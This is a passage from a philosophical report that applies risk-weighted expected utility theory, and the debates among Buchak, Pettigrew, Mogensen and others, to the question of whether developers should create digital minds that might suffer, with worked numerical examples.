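Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this remedy fails with a second example, "City or Suburb?". Wherever a couple lives, their child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, so suppose the two possible lives are worth 10.5 and −5.5 there, and 10 and −6 in the city. A child raised in the suburb would become risk-averse, and by its own attitude its prospects would be worth −1.5. A child raised in the city would become risk-seeking, and by its own attitude its prospects would be worth about 5.3. The remedy therefore implies that the couple should choose the city, where the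 child would be worse off whether things went well or badly. It also requires two risk functions in a single choice, which violates REU.

Pettigrew anticipates some of this difficulty. He says we should at least reject a risky option if we would reject it on behalf of each possible population taken alone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and add that the puzzles return if all are risk-averse but to different degrees. If the city child had the risk function *p*^1.5, for instance, its prospects would be worth −0.34, and the couple should still move to the city.

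### Minds whose makers choose the attitude

Parents have little control over how cautious their children become, but the makers of digital minds might be able to choose. (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh write about children. The application to designed minds is this report's own.)

Suppose a developer is considering two designs. Each has a 99% chance of producing minds that flourish, worth 1, and a 1% chance of producing minds that suffer, worth −60. Minds of the first design would have the risk function *p*², and minds of the second would be risk-neutral. If we judge each design by the risk attitudes of the minds it would produce, the first is worth −0.21 and the second 0.39. The developer should then not build the first but may build the second, although both offer the same prospects. She may build the second even if its minds would fare slightly worse, with flourishing worth 0.9 and suffering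 −61, because that gamble is still worth 0.28 to them.

Buchak's principle doesn't prevent this. The cautious default applies only when we don't know the other person's attitude to risk, and the developer knows the minds' attitude because she chose it. If the minds of the second design suffer, they can't complain that they would have given more weight to avoiding suffering than she did. They could complain that she made them so willing to accept the gamble, but that complaint has no role in the principle.

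Under Pettigrew's average, the number of minds matters too. Suppose ten billion humans have the risk function *p*² and each counts ten times as much as a risk-neutral individual. Including a trillion risk-neutral digital minds in the average raises the break-even ratio at a 1% chance of suffering from 49.3 to about 91. At a severity ratio of 60, the humans' attitudes alone would favour abstaining, but the average that includes the digital minds favours creating them.

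Developers would also have reasons unrelated to the minds' own good for choosing a particular attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines how designers should set an AI agent's attitude to risk so that the agent serves its users and society. An attitude chosen for those purposes is poor evidence of which risks it would be fair to impose on the mind itself.

One solution is to disregard any attitude to risk that the chooser has installed. But then the developer has no attitude to defer to, so she must use either the cautious default or her own risk function.

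### Adding up people or adding up outcomes

Mogensen has a more general objection, which applies even when everyone has the same risk function. When a choice affects several people, we can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and calculate the REU of the total, or we can calculate each person's REU separately and add up the results. If the same people exist in every outcome, the two methods always agree under expected utility but can disagree under REU.

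His example uses the Allais gambles, in which we draw one of a hundred tickets. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function *p*². As before, $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. The table gives the two options.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 |
| Option E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0121 |
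| Option F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option F: Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both people prefer F. But under both options, the total is 3 on tickets 90–99 and 1 on all the other tickets. The total therefore has an REU of 1.02 under both, and someone who applies REU to the total is indifferent between them.

Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires choosing F. Buchak's principle is meant to avoid exposing people to risks they wouldn't take for themselves, and neither Afryea nor Beom-seok would choose E. So anyone who finds the principle attractive should add up each person's REU. But a consequentialist can't do that, because she cares only about how good the outcomes are. Whichever ticket we draw, E and F lead to the same two levels of well-being and differ only in which person gets which, so she has no reason to prefer F.

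Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use nearly the same example but conclude that people's preferences about risk don't reflect their best interests. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that Buchak's own way of applying her theory of distribution to risky choices can go against everyone's rational preferences and can guarantee a worse distribution.

Adding up each person's REU works only if everyone exists in every outcome. Mogensen argues that someone has no level of welfare in an outcome where she doesn't exist, so her REU is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. The REU of total welfare is still defined, because we can add up the welfare of those who exist in each outcome. We can therefore set the total value of abstaining from creating digital minds at 0 without implying that minds we never create have a welfare of 0.

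Some philosophers say that a person who doesn't exist has a welfare of 0. Mogensen finds this as incredible as the claim that logic has a temperature. Another option is to consider only the people who are certain to exist, and to treat effects on everyone else as a separate, more impersonal part of morality. He thinks this is reasonable, but it makes respect for people's attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future. It also makes such respect largely irrelevant to creating digital minds, if which ones come to exist depends on how events turn out.

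A natural repair is to group together the outcomes in which the same people exist and work out each person's REU on the assumption that one of these outcomes occurs. We add these up to get a value for each possible population, and then apply REU to the gamble over populations. When the same people exist in every outcome, this reduces to adding up each person's REU, as Mogensen thinks it should.

He tests the repair with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, everyone has the risk function *p*², and a dash means the person doesn't exist.

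| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only difference between the gambles is that in state 3 of H, Csaba exists and has a life worth living.

In G, a different population exists in each state, so the three populations are worth 4, 10 and 10. The probability of doing better than 4 is 2/3, which has a weight of 4/9, so G is worth 4 + (4/9) × 6 = 6.67.

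In H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so we have to treat them as one event. Given that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 under *p*², and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25. The population in that event is therefore worth 5.25, and H is worth 4 + (4/9) × 1.25 = 4.56.

So the repaired rule ranks H below G, although H differs from G only by adding a life worth living. This happens because the rule replaces a group of outcomes with a single value before it applies the risk function again. That replacement wouldn't change the gamble's value under expected utility, but it does under REU. If we instead apply REU to the total welfare in each state, H is worth 6.78 and G 6.67, which is the sensible order.

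Mogensen says he knows of no principle that gives acceptable results when the population varies and also respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. Such a principle might exist, but until someone finds one, Buchak can't assume that her own principle extends from a single person to the whole future.

### Pettigrew's reply

In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of this argument. He first considers the objection that a utilitarian who wants to justify her choice to the people affected must value something other than their welfare. He replies that utilitarianism settles our ends but doesn't settle all the means. For example, Asa and Bea might have the same evidence but rationally disagree about whether a stock index is 50% or 25% likely to rise. Facts about total welfare don't determine which probability a utilitarian should use on their behalf.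 Without changing her view of which outcomes are good, she can use one that she can justify to both of them. Pettigrew thinks she can choose a risk function in the same way.

Pettigrew next considers a case in which Asa and Bea would both reject the utilitarian's choice. A safe option gives each of them 2 units. A gamble gives 5 units to one of them and nothing to the other, and each is equally likely to win. If they both have the risk function *p*², each values the gamble at 1.25 and prefers the safe option. But the gamble is certain to produce 5 units in total, and the safe option produces only 4, so a utilitarian picks the gamble whatever her attitude to risk. Pettigrew argues that she primarily has to justify to them her choice of probabilities and risk function, rather than her choice between the options. If they protest that they both preferred the safe option, she can answer that they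 were solving a different problem, since each was considering only their own welfare and she was considering the total.

Expected utility faces a version of the same problem, as Pettigrew showed in his original paper. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has the risk function *p*^1.4. One option gives Ann an even chance of 12 or −8 and gives Bob 0. The other gives Bob that gamble and gives Ann 1. Ann and Bob both prefer the first option. But total welfare is 1 unit higher under the second however the gamble turns out, so someone who maximises expected total welfare has to choose it against both their preferences.

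Mogensen isn't persuaded. He takes consequentialism to be the view that the only moral reasons come from the rational pursuit of good outcomes. If that pursuit doesn't favour any one risk function, a consequentialist should conclude that nothing does. A duty to use the risk function of the people affected would have to come from some other ideal, such as respect for persons.

He also thinks any such ideal would tell us to choose F for Afryea and Beom-seok. E and F tie for the highest REU for the total under any risk function. So if we chose E and told them that it has the highest REU under the risk function they share, that wouldn't show that we had considered their attitudes to risk.

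Mogensen has the stronger argument, because only the first example gives the utilitarian a reason to overrule the people affected. Deferring to Asa and Bea would reduce total welfare by one unit, whereas deferring to Afryea and Beom-seok would not reduce it at all. Pettigrew's view still doesn't require deferring to Afryea and Beom-seok. If E paid Afryea one dollar more whichever ticket came up, a utilitarian on Pettigrew's view would even have to choose E against the wishes of both.

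Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's attitudes to risk might lead some people to favour extinction, but only if they reject consequentialism. Pettigrew's argument was directed at longtermists who accept it.

### The chooser's own risk function

These objections apply to the second version of Pettigrew's argument. They don't affect the first version, in which the chooser uses her own risk function, and they don't show that it is wrong to be cautious about total welfare. If morality requires neither a particular attitude to risk nor deference to anyone else's, a developer may take any rational attitude, cautious or bold, when deciding whether to create digital minds.

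Some philosophers think the person responsible for a decision should choose the attitude to risk. Thoma discusses Luc Bovens's suggestion that someone who decides for others may be more cautious than they would be, because she cannot accept a terrible outcome happening "on my watch". Thoma replies that if the attitude is hers to choose, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than they are but not bolder.

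Equally informed people with different risk functions can reach different verdicts without either having made a mistake. Suppose two company directors agree that digital minds would have a 1% chance of suffering and that suffering would be 45 times as bad as flourishing would be good. One has the risk function *p*^1.5, values creating them at 0.31 and votes to go ahead. The other has *p*^2.5, values it at −0.14 and votes against. Sharing evidence won't resolve their disagreement, because they already have the same evidence. New evidence would do so only if it changed the gamble enough for both risk functions to give the same verdict.

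The directors can settle the matter with a vote, but separate companies can't. If ten companies could each create digital minds and each followed its own risk function, digital minds would exist as soon as the least cautious company was willing to create them.

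## One gamble or many: how the choice is delimited

Suppose ten companies each have their own design for digital minds, and all use the risk function *p*². A batch of each design has a 10% chance of suffering, worth −5, and otherwise flourishes, worth 1. The expected utility of creating a batch is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but its REU is 0.81 − 0.95 = −0.14, so each company refuses. But if the ten batches succeed or fail independently, and one person with the same risk function decides about all of them together, the REU of creating all ten is 0.99, so she creates them.

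A gamble's *risk penalty* is the gap between its expected utility and its REU. For a single batch the penalty is 0.54, but it depends on what else we count as part of the gamble.

### Several batches at once

The table gives the value of creating several independent batches, judged by their total.

| Batches | Expected utility | Risk penalty | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | −0.18 |
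| 4 | 1.6 | 1.67 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.95 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.01 | +0.99 |
| 100 | 40 | 10.1 | +29.9 |

Good and bad results partly cancel across independent batches, so the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches. The penalty grows at roughly the same rate, while the expected total grows in proportion to the number of batches. With a hundred batches, the chooser expects about ten to suffer, with a standard deviation of three. The total is negative only if at least 17 suffer, which has a probability of about 2%.

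The number of batches she needs depends on how good the gamble is on average. If suffering were eight times as bad as flourishing is good, instead of five, she would need about 230 batches. At nine times, the expected utility is zero and no number of batches is enough, because some penalty always remains.

The averaging fails if the batches are copies of one design, because any mistake the designers have made about what makes it suffer applies to every copy. A hundred such batches amount to one gamble a hundred times as large, worth −14 instead of about +30. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap to copy, which would make expansion by copying the easiest kind.

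Different designs can share mistakes too, for instance if their makers all rely on the same wrong theory of welfare. Let *c* be the chance of a shared mistake that makes every batch suffer, and suppose the rest of each batch's 10% risk is independent. With very many batches, the value per batch under *p*² approaches 0.4 − 5.4*c*. She creates the batches if *c* is below about 7.4%, so she can accept most of the 10% risk being shared, but not nearly all of it.

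The verdict for each of the ten companies also depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose each cares about the total and doesn't yet know how the other batches have turned out. A company that expects one other to go ahead refuses, because two batches are worth less than one. If it expects two others to go ahead, it goes ahead too, because a third batch raises the total from −0.18 to −0.15. So the companies could all abstain or all create.

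### Deciding one batch at a time

In her climate essay, Buchak says that we should evaluate entire choice paths, not each choice in isolation, and that attitudes to risk therefore matter most in one-shot gambles. She compares a coin flip for ten dollars with a sure four dollars. Someone who has the risk function *p*² and values money linearly prefers the sure four dollars to a single flip, but prefers a series of eight or more flips to the same number of sure payments.

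Some philosophers think this leaves Buchak's theory with few distinctive recommendations. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, under common assumptions, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to courses of action that extend over time, and that REU then recommends approximately what expected utility does. She adds that relaxing these assumptions undermines the claim that the theory describes a steady disposition towards risk. Zhao makes a similar argument about morality in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. He argues that anyone who considers a whole series of decisions and isn't extremely risk-averse would want us to maximise expected value every time.

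Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that, for any continuous risk function and any two options with different expected values, REU agrees with expected value about which repeated option is better, given enough independent repetitions. The same holds for a choice made only once if enough other risky decisions follow it, provided their outcomes are independent and their spreads neither shrink to zero nor grow without limit.

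Wilkinson nevertheless thinks risk aversion can lead to different verdicts from expected value. For any fixed number of repetitions, this happens if the risk function is cautious enough, and for any fixed series of later decisions, it happens if the stakes are high enough. His examples of choices that people make once are Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Borlaug's to breed new kinds of wheat. Creating digital minds on an astronomical scale would be another.

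It can also take more repetitions than Wilkinson suggests before a risk-averse person prefers the gamble. In one of his examples, the choice is between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. He reports that eleven repetitions are enough for someone with the risk function *p*². That can't be right, because after eleven tries there is still a chance of about 90% that nobody has been cured. To her, the eleven gambles together are worth about as much as 1.1 certain cures, while the safe option provides 11. The REU formula gives about 320,000 repetitions, because the gamble's expected advantage is only 1%, but this correction doesn't affect his theorem.

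Evaluating a series together also doesn't help someone who can't keep to a plan. In what Wilkinson calls *resolute choice*, a person picks the best plan for the whole series and carries it out. Under *sophisticated choice*, she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best option given that prediction. Suppose she can create five batches one after another and learns how each has fared before deciding on the next. The fifth batch, taken alone, is worth −0.14, so she will refuse it. Knowing this, she has no reason to accept the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier batch. A sophisticated chooser therefore creates none, while a resolute chooser creates all five, which together are worth +0.05.

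### Uncertainty about everything else

So far we have treated abstaining as worth exactly 0. But someone who cares about the total welfare in the universe doesn't know what that total is. She is unsure, for example, how much animals have suffered on Earth and whether there is life elsewhere. Creating digital minds changes none of this, but her uncertainty about it changes how risky creating them looks.

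Suppose her uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation *τ* of 10, independent of how the digital minds fare. Under *p*², a gamble is worth the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, so a normally distributed total is worth its mean minus 1/√π times its standard deviation. Abstaining is therefore worth −10/√π, or about −5.64.

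Creating a batch raises the mean by 0.4. The batch has a variance *σ*² of 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3.24, so the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to √103.24, or 10.16. The total is still almost normal, and the penalty for the batch is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}-\tau}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.09$$

The penalty has fallen from 0.54 to 0.09, so creating is better than abstaining by about 0.31. Digital suffering alone no longer makes a future one of the worst, because most of the worst futures are bad for other reasons. The extra weight *p*² gives to bad futures therefore falls mostly on things she can't affect.

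This works only if the stakes are modest compared with the background. When they are much larger, the approximation fails and the penalty again grows in proportion to the stakes. This background can reduce the penalty by at most about 1.02 units, however large the gamble. She creates only if flourishing is worth less than about 7.25 and suffering is no worse than about −36. If they are worth 10 and −50, the expected gain is 4 and the penalty is about 4.4, so she abstains. The size of the stakes can therefore change the verdict here, though it can't when abstaining is certain to be worth 0.

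The background must also be independent of the gamble. If life elsewhere builds digital minds on similar principles, whatever makes ours suffer may make theirs suffer too. By the same approximation, a correlation of about 0.3 between the batch's welfare and that of the rest of the universe would be enough to make her refuse again.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that background uncertainty can sometimes settle a choice for every risk function at once. He compares doing nothing with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Without background uncertainty, neither option stochastically dominates the other. Now add a large, independent uncertainty about the total value of the world, counting each life as one unit. For any threshold, the gamble raises the total past it if the gamble succeeds and the background is up to two units below, and lowers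 the total under it if the gamble fails and the background is up to one unit above. If the background's probability density is spread out enough, the gamble raises the chance of passing each threshold, so it dominates doing nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a batch of digital minds. Creating the batch raises the total above a threshold with probability 0.9 if the background is within one unit below it, and lowers the total below the threshold with probability 0.1 if the background is within five units above it. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails thin out exponentially, creating dominates abstaining once the standard deviation is above about 7.7. Anyone with a strictly increasing risk function then creates the batch, however steep the function is near certainty, and this includes *p*^100 and the root function.

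A normally distributed background doesn't have this effect, because its tails thin out too fast. With a standard deviation of 10, someone with the risk function *p*² creates, but someone with a high enough power still abstains. So the verdict for very cautious people depends on the shape of the far tails of their uncertainty about the universe, which nobody knows.

Tarsney argues that anyone who judges options partly by the total value in the resulting world cannot avoid a large background with thick enough tails. Dominance can then constrain choices almost as tightly as expected value does. In one of his illustrations, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the gamble when the chance of saving them is above 25%. Against a Laplace background that spans about a thousand lives, dominance requires taking it once that chance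 reaches about 25.2%.

He also proves that dominance is much harder to get when an option's advantage rests on tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs. He counts this in his theory's favour, because it leaves us free to decline such gambles. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks.

Whether the argument covers digital minds depends on how bad the suffering outcome would be. For the batch above, the Laplace background needs a standard deviation about 1.5 times the disvalue of suffering. A small experiment would easily meet that condition, but a population of suffering minds spread over many star systems might not, unless we are also very uncertain about welfare far beyond those systems.

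A critic might find it absurd that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect what we build here. One way to avoid this is to apply the risk function only to the difference one's choice makes, as in one of the rules Rethink Priorities tested. The background uncertainty then has no effect, and the single batch is worth −0.14 again. But someone who does this cares about whether her own choice made the world worse, as well as about how the world turns out.

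### When abstaining leaves some risk

Background uncertainty is about welfare that the choice doesn't affect. Abstaining may also leave some chance of digital suffering, as in the earlier cases where other people create the minds. Suppose that chance is 1.5%, and that the 10% chance of suffering after creating already includes it. Abstaining is then worth

$$-5 \times (1 - 0.985^2) \approx -0.149$$

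This is slightly worse than −0.14, so someone with the risk function *p*² now creates. A residual risk of about 1.41% is enough to change the verdict. The break-even severity ratio has risen from 4.26 to 5.06, just above the actual ratio of 5.

The verdict depends on whether the 10% includes the residual risk. If the 1.5% is added to the 10%, the chance of suffering after creating is 11.5%, creating is worth −0.30, and she abstains. A developer who says that "someone else will do it anyway" therefore has to show that her own minds would partly replace the others, because otherwise she only adds to the risk.

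### Which outcomes are final

We have treated flourishing as a single outcome worth 1. Suppose it is an average of two equally likely futures, one worth 2 and one worth 0. Expected utility is still 0.4, but the gamble now has three outcomes, and its REU under *p*² falls from −0.14 to −5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.2025 × 2, or about −0.55. Splitting suffering instead, into equally likely outcomes worth −1 and −9, lowers REU only to −0.16.

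Thoma and Weisberg illustrate the general problem with a gamble that gives 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. Under *p*² its REU is 5/9. If we group the two lower outcomes, they become an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth ¼ under *p*². The grouped gamble then has a two-thirds chance of ¼ and a one-third chance of 2, so its REU is 4/9. Grouping changes the REU, but it would not change the expected utility if the grouped outcome were valued at its average.

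In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak agrees that the two calculations differ but calls the grouped one a mistake. On her view, risk weights apply only to *outcomes*, which are valuable for their own sake. An even chance of 0 or 1 is a *sub-gamble*, which has no fixed utility because its contribution depends on the larger gamble containing it. Mogensen's repaired rule for varying populations went wrong by replacing a sub-gamble with a fixed utility. Buchak regards the need for more detail as a merit of her theory, since the detail is what ultimately matters.

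The mistake is easy to make with digital minds. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its design is defective. Defective designs suffer half the time and sound ones always flourish, so the overall chance of suffering is 10%, as before. A committee might first value the defective case, at −3.5 under *p*², and then weigh it against the sound one. This gives −0.62, but the correct figure is −0.14. If the suffering outcome were worth −4, the correct figure would be +0.05 and the committee's would be −0.35, so the committee would reject minds whose creation has positive value under its own risk function.

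But following Buchak's instruction reintroduces the background. Thoma and Weisberg get their risk-seeking result in the Allais choices by replacing each prize with a normal distribution of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 when a million dollars is worth 1. The "sure" million is then worth 0.887 under *p*², and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.900. They add that someone who can't model every final outcome would do better to use expected utility as a shortcut, because grouping outcomes doesn't change it and it usually agrees with a full REU calculation.

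Buchak replies that a million dollars gives security mainly by making the worst lives unlikely, so the distribution should have a long thin tail of bad results. On some such assumptions, *p*² recovers the usual Allais preferences. She also argues that people are meant to take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value, and that the preferences then show a reasonable way of thinking about risk even if real money is more complicated. This second reply defends the theory, but it doesn't help someone who actually has to decide about digital minds, whose calculation should include whatever else they care about and are uncertain of.

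### Refusing free information

A developer could also change the gamble by testing a design before creating any minds. If testing costs nothing, an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse. Buchak showed in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking for more evidence before deciding is not instrumentally rational when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gains from evidence that isn't misleading.

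Suppose the single batch, again with no background and no residual risk, can be tested for free. The test passes 90% of the designs that would flourish, but also 70% of those that would suffer. A pass lowers the chance of suffering from 10% to about 8%, so someone with the risk function *p*² values creating at +0.08 and goes ahead. A fail raises the chance to 25%, and she abstains.

Before the test, she can work out where this leads. There is a 7% chance that the design passes and the minds suffer, a 12% chance that it fails and she creates nothing, and an 81% chance that it passes and they flourish. The REU of taking the test is

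$$-5 + 0.93^2 \times 5 + 0.81^2 \times 1 \approx -0.02$$

Declining the test and abstaining is worth 0, so she declines. An expected-utility maximiser takes the test because it raises her expected utility from 0.40 to 0.46.

The person with *p*² accepts some tests and refuses others. A perfectly reliable test for suffering is worth 0.81 to her, because it never leads her to create minds that suffer. If a test passes 90% of the good designs, she takes it as long as it passes fewer than about 68% of the bad ones. She refuses it only between 68% and 77%, where a pass would lead her to create the minds but, before taking the test, she considers that plan too risky. Above 77%, she wouldn't create them even after a pass. In the earlier case of systems that probably feel nothing, she would have turned down even a perfect test of sentience, which would not have told her whether they would suffer.

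*Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to form accurate beliefs. Anyone who thinks a developer should always look at free evidence about her systems' welfare therefore has reason to doubt that REU is the right rule for her.

The developer could also commit in advance to abstaining unless the design passes a stricter test, or let someone else decide what to do with the result. Free evidence never makes her worse off if she can commit to a plan before seeing it, because she could plan to ignore it.

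Her refusal also depends on what she counts as part of the gamble. If she includes the normally distributed background from before, she would create the batch without any test, for a gain of 0.31 over abstaining. Taking the same weak test and creating only after a pass raises that gain to about 0.39, so she takes the test.
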